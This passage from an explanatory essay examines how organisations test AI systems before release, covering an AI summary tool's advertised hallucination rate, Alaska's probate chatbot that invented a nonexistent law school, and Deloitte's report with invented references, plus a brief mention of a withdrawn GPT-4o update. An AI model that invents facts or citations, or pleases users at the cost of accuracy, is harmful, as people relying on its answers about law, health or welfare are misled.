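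The claim also depends on whether a case is a single statement or a whole summary. If it were a statement, and each summary contained 60, as in the evaluation of IP Insights, about one summary in 1,700 would contain a severe hallucination. A test of 300,000 statements would then need only 5,000 summaries, or more if errors cluster in some summaries.

An automated detector would be cheaper, but if it wrongly flagged one in 1,000 sound cases, it would raise about 300 false alarms in a test that should contain at most three severe errors.

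The settlement did not establish the product's true error rate, so the case does not show that the hospitals received dangerous summaries. It does show that a purchasing gate can fail when the buyer compares the advertised rate with its own limit without testing the product. The hospitals could have asked for the number of cases, the definition of "severe" and the raw results, then checked a few hundred of their own summaries for errors. This check could not have confirmed the advertised rate, but it could have revealed a rate of 1% or 2%.

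### The Alaska court system's probate chatbot

Testing by Alaska's courts delayed the launch of their chatbot, which was meant to answer the public's questions about probate, the legal process for dealing with a dead person's property. NBC News reported in January 2026 that the project was supposed to take three months but had lasted more than a year.

The team had told the chatbot to use only the court system's own material, but it still invented information. When asked where to find legal help, it suggested the alumni network of a law school in Alaska, although the state has no law school. Stacey Marz, the court system's administrative director, was concerned that people who acted on inaccurate or incomplete answers could suffer real harm.

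The team first wrote a test of 91 questions, but having people evaluate the answers took too long. It cut the test to 16 questions, including some that the chatbot had previously got wrong, some difficult ones and some basic ones that the team expected people to ask often.

That set is reasonable for checking whether a known fault has returned, but far too small to show that the error rate is low. Even if the questions were a random sample of what people ask, 16 right answers would show only that at most 17% of answers are wrong. With 91 right answers, the limit would be 3.2%. A chatbot that was wrong 5% of the time would pass the 16-question test 44% of the time.

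The courts also scaled back their ambitions for the chatbot. They had hoped it could do the work of their self-help centre's staff, but Marz was no longer confident that it could. They planned to launch it in late January 2026. Narrowing a system's purpose can make it safer without a better model, because staff can exclude the kinds of question it handles badly.

For most of the project, the courts served as a good deployment gate, accepting a long delay when the chatbot's answers were not good enough. The delay did harm if people who could have used a working chatbot went without help. But the caution was probably justified, because probate mistakes can be expensive and hard to reverse, and people could still use the existing self-help service.

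### Deloitte's refund

Deloitte delivered a report containing invented papers and an invented court quotation to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which accepted it. Neither the firm nor the department noticed the fabrications before publication. The report reviewed a system that automatically penalises people on welfare who miss their obligations, so errors in its legal analysis concerned people's income.

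Christopher Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors after the department published the report in 2025. He noticed that it credited one of the university's law professors with a nonexistent book on a subject outside her field. He reported about 20 errors and alerted the press. Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong, corrected the report and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

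Rudge's knowledge of the subject helped him spot the fabricated book. The public record doesn't show whether the firm's reviewers lacked that knowledge, deferred to fluent text because of automation bias, or never checked the references.

Checking a small sample of the references would probably have caught the problem. The original list had 141 entries and the corrected one had 127. If the 14 missing entries were all invented, looking up ten references at random would have had a 66% chance of finding at least one of them, and looking up 20 a 90% chance. At six minutes per reference, checking 20 would have taken two hours. Checking all 141 would have taken about 14 hours, which is little time for a report that cost $290,000.

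Checking that the references existed would not have exposed the false quotation, because the court case was real. A reviewer would have had to look for the quoted passage in the judgment. An organisation should therefore require evidence of specific checks, such as a list of the references a named person has opened, rather than a signature stating that somebody has reviewed the report.

The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. The recommendations may still be sound despite a bad footnote, but if removing the invented evidence made no difference to the conclusions, readers may reasonably ask what evidence supported them.

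### Why some cases become public

These cases became public for reasons unrelated to how common such cases are. Millions of people could see GPT-4o's behaviour, and GPT-6.1 Astra was an expected product from a closely watched company. A state official investigated Pieces, journalists covered the Alaska project, and an expert happened to read Deloitte's report. A report with equally false references could stay on a government website for years if no such expert read it.

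A team that finds a fault, repairs it and launches a week later has little reason to announce what happened, so successful blocks rarely become public. Wrongly blocked releases are even harder to find, because a rejected system has no users who could show that it worked well, and the organisation may never discover its mistake. The blocks that companies do announce are probably not typical either, since announcing one can improve a company's reputation for safety.

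The number of public failures is a poor guide to how well gates work. Suppose two industries each develop 100 systems that are too poor to release. In the first, gates stop 90 of them, and the press discovers half of the ten that get through. In the second, gates stop only 50, and the press discovers a tenth of the rest. Both industries have five public failures, although the second releases five times as many poor systems.

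OpenAI's account of GPT-4o comes closest to giving the total number of releases needed to calculate a failure rate. The company reported five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If those include the one it withdrew, one in five failed badly enough to be withdrawn. Even if the five were a random sample of such updates, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 0.5% to 72%.
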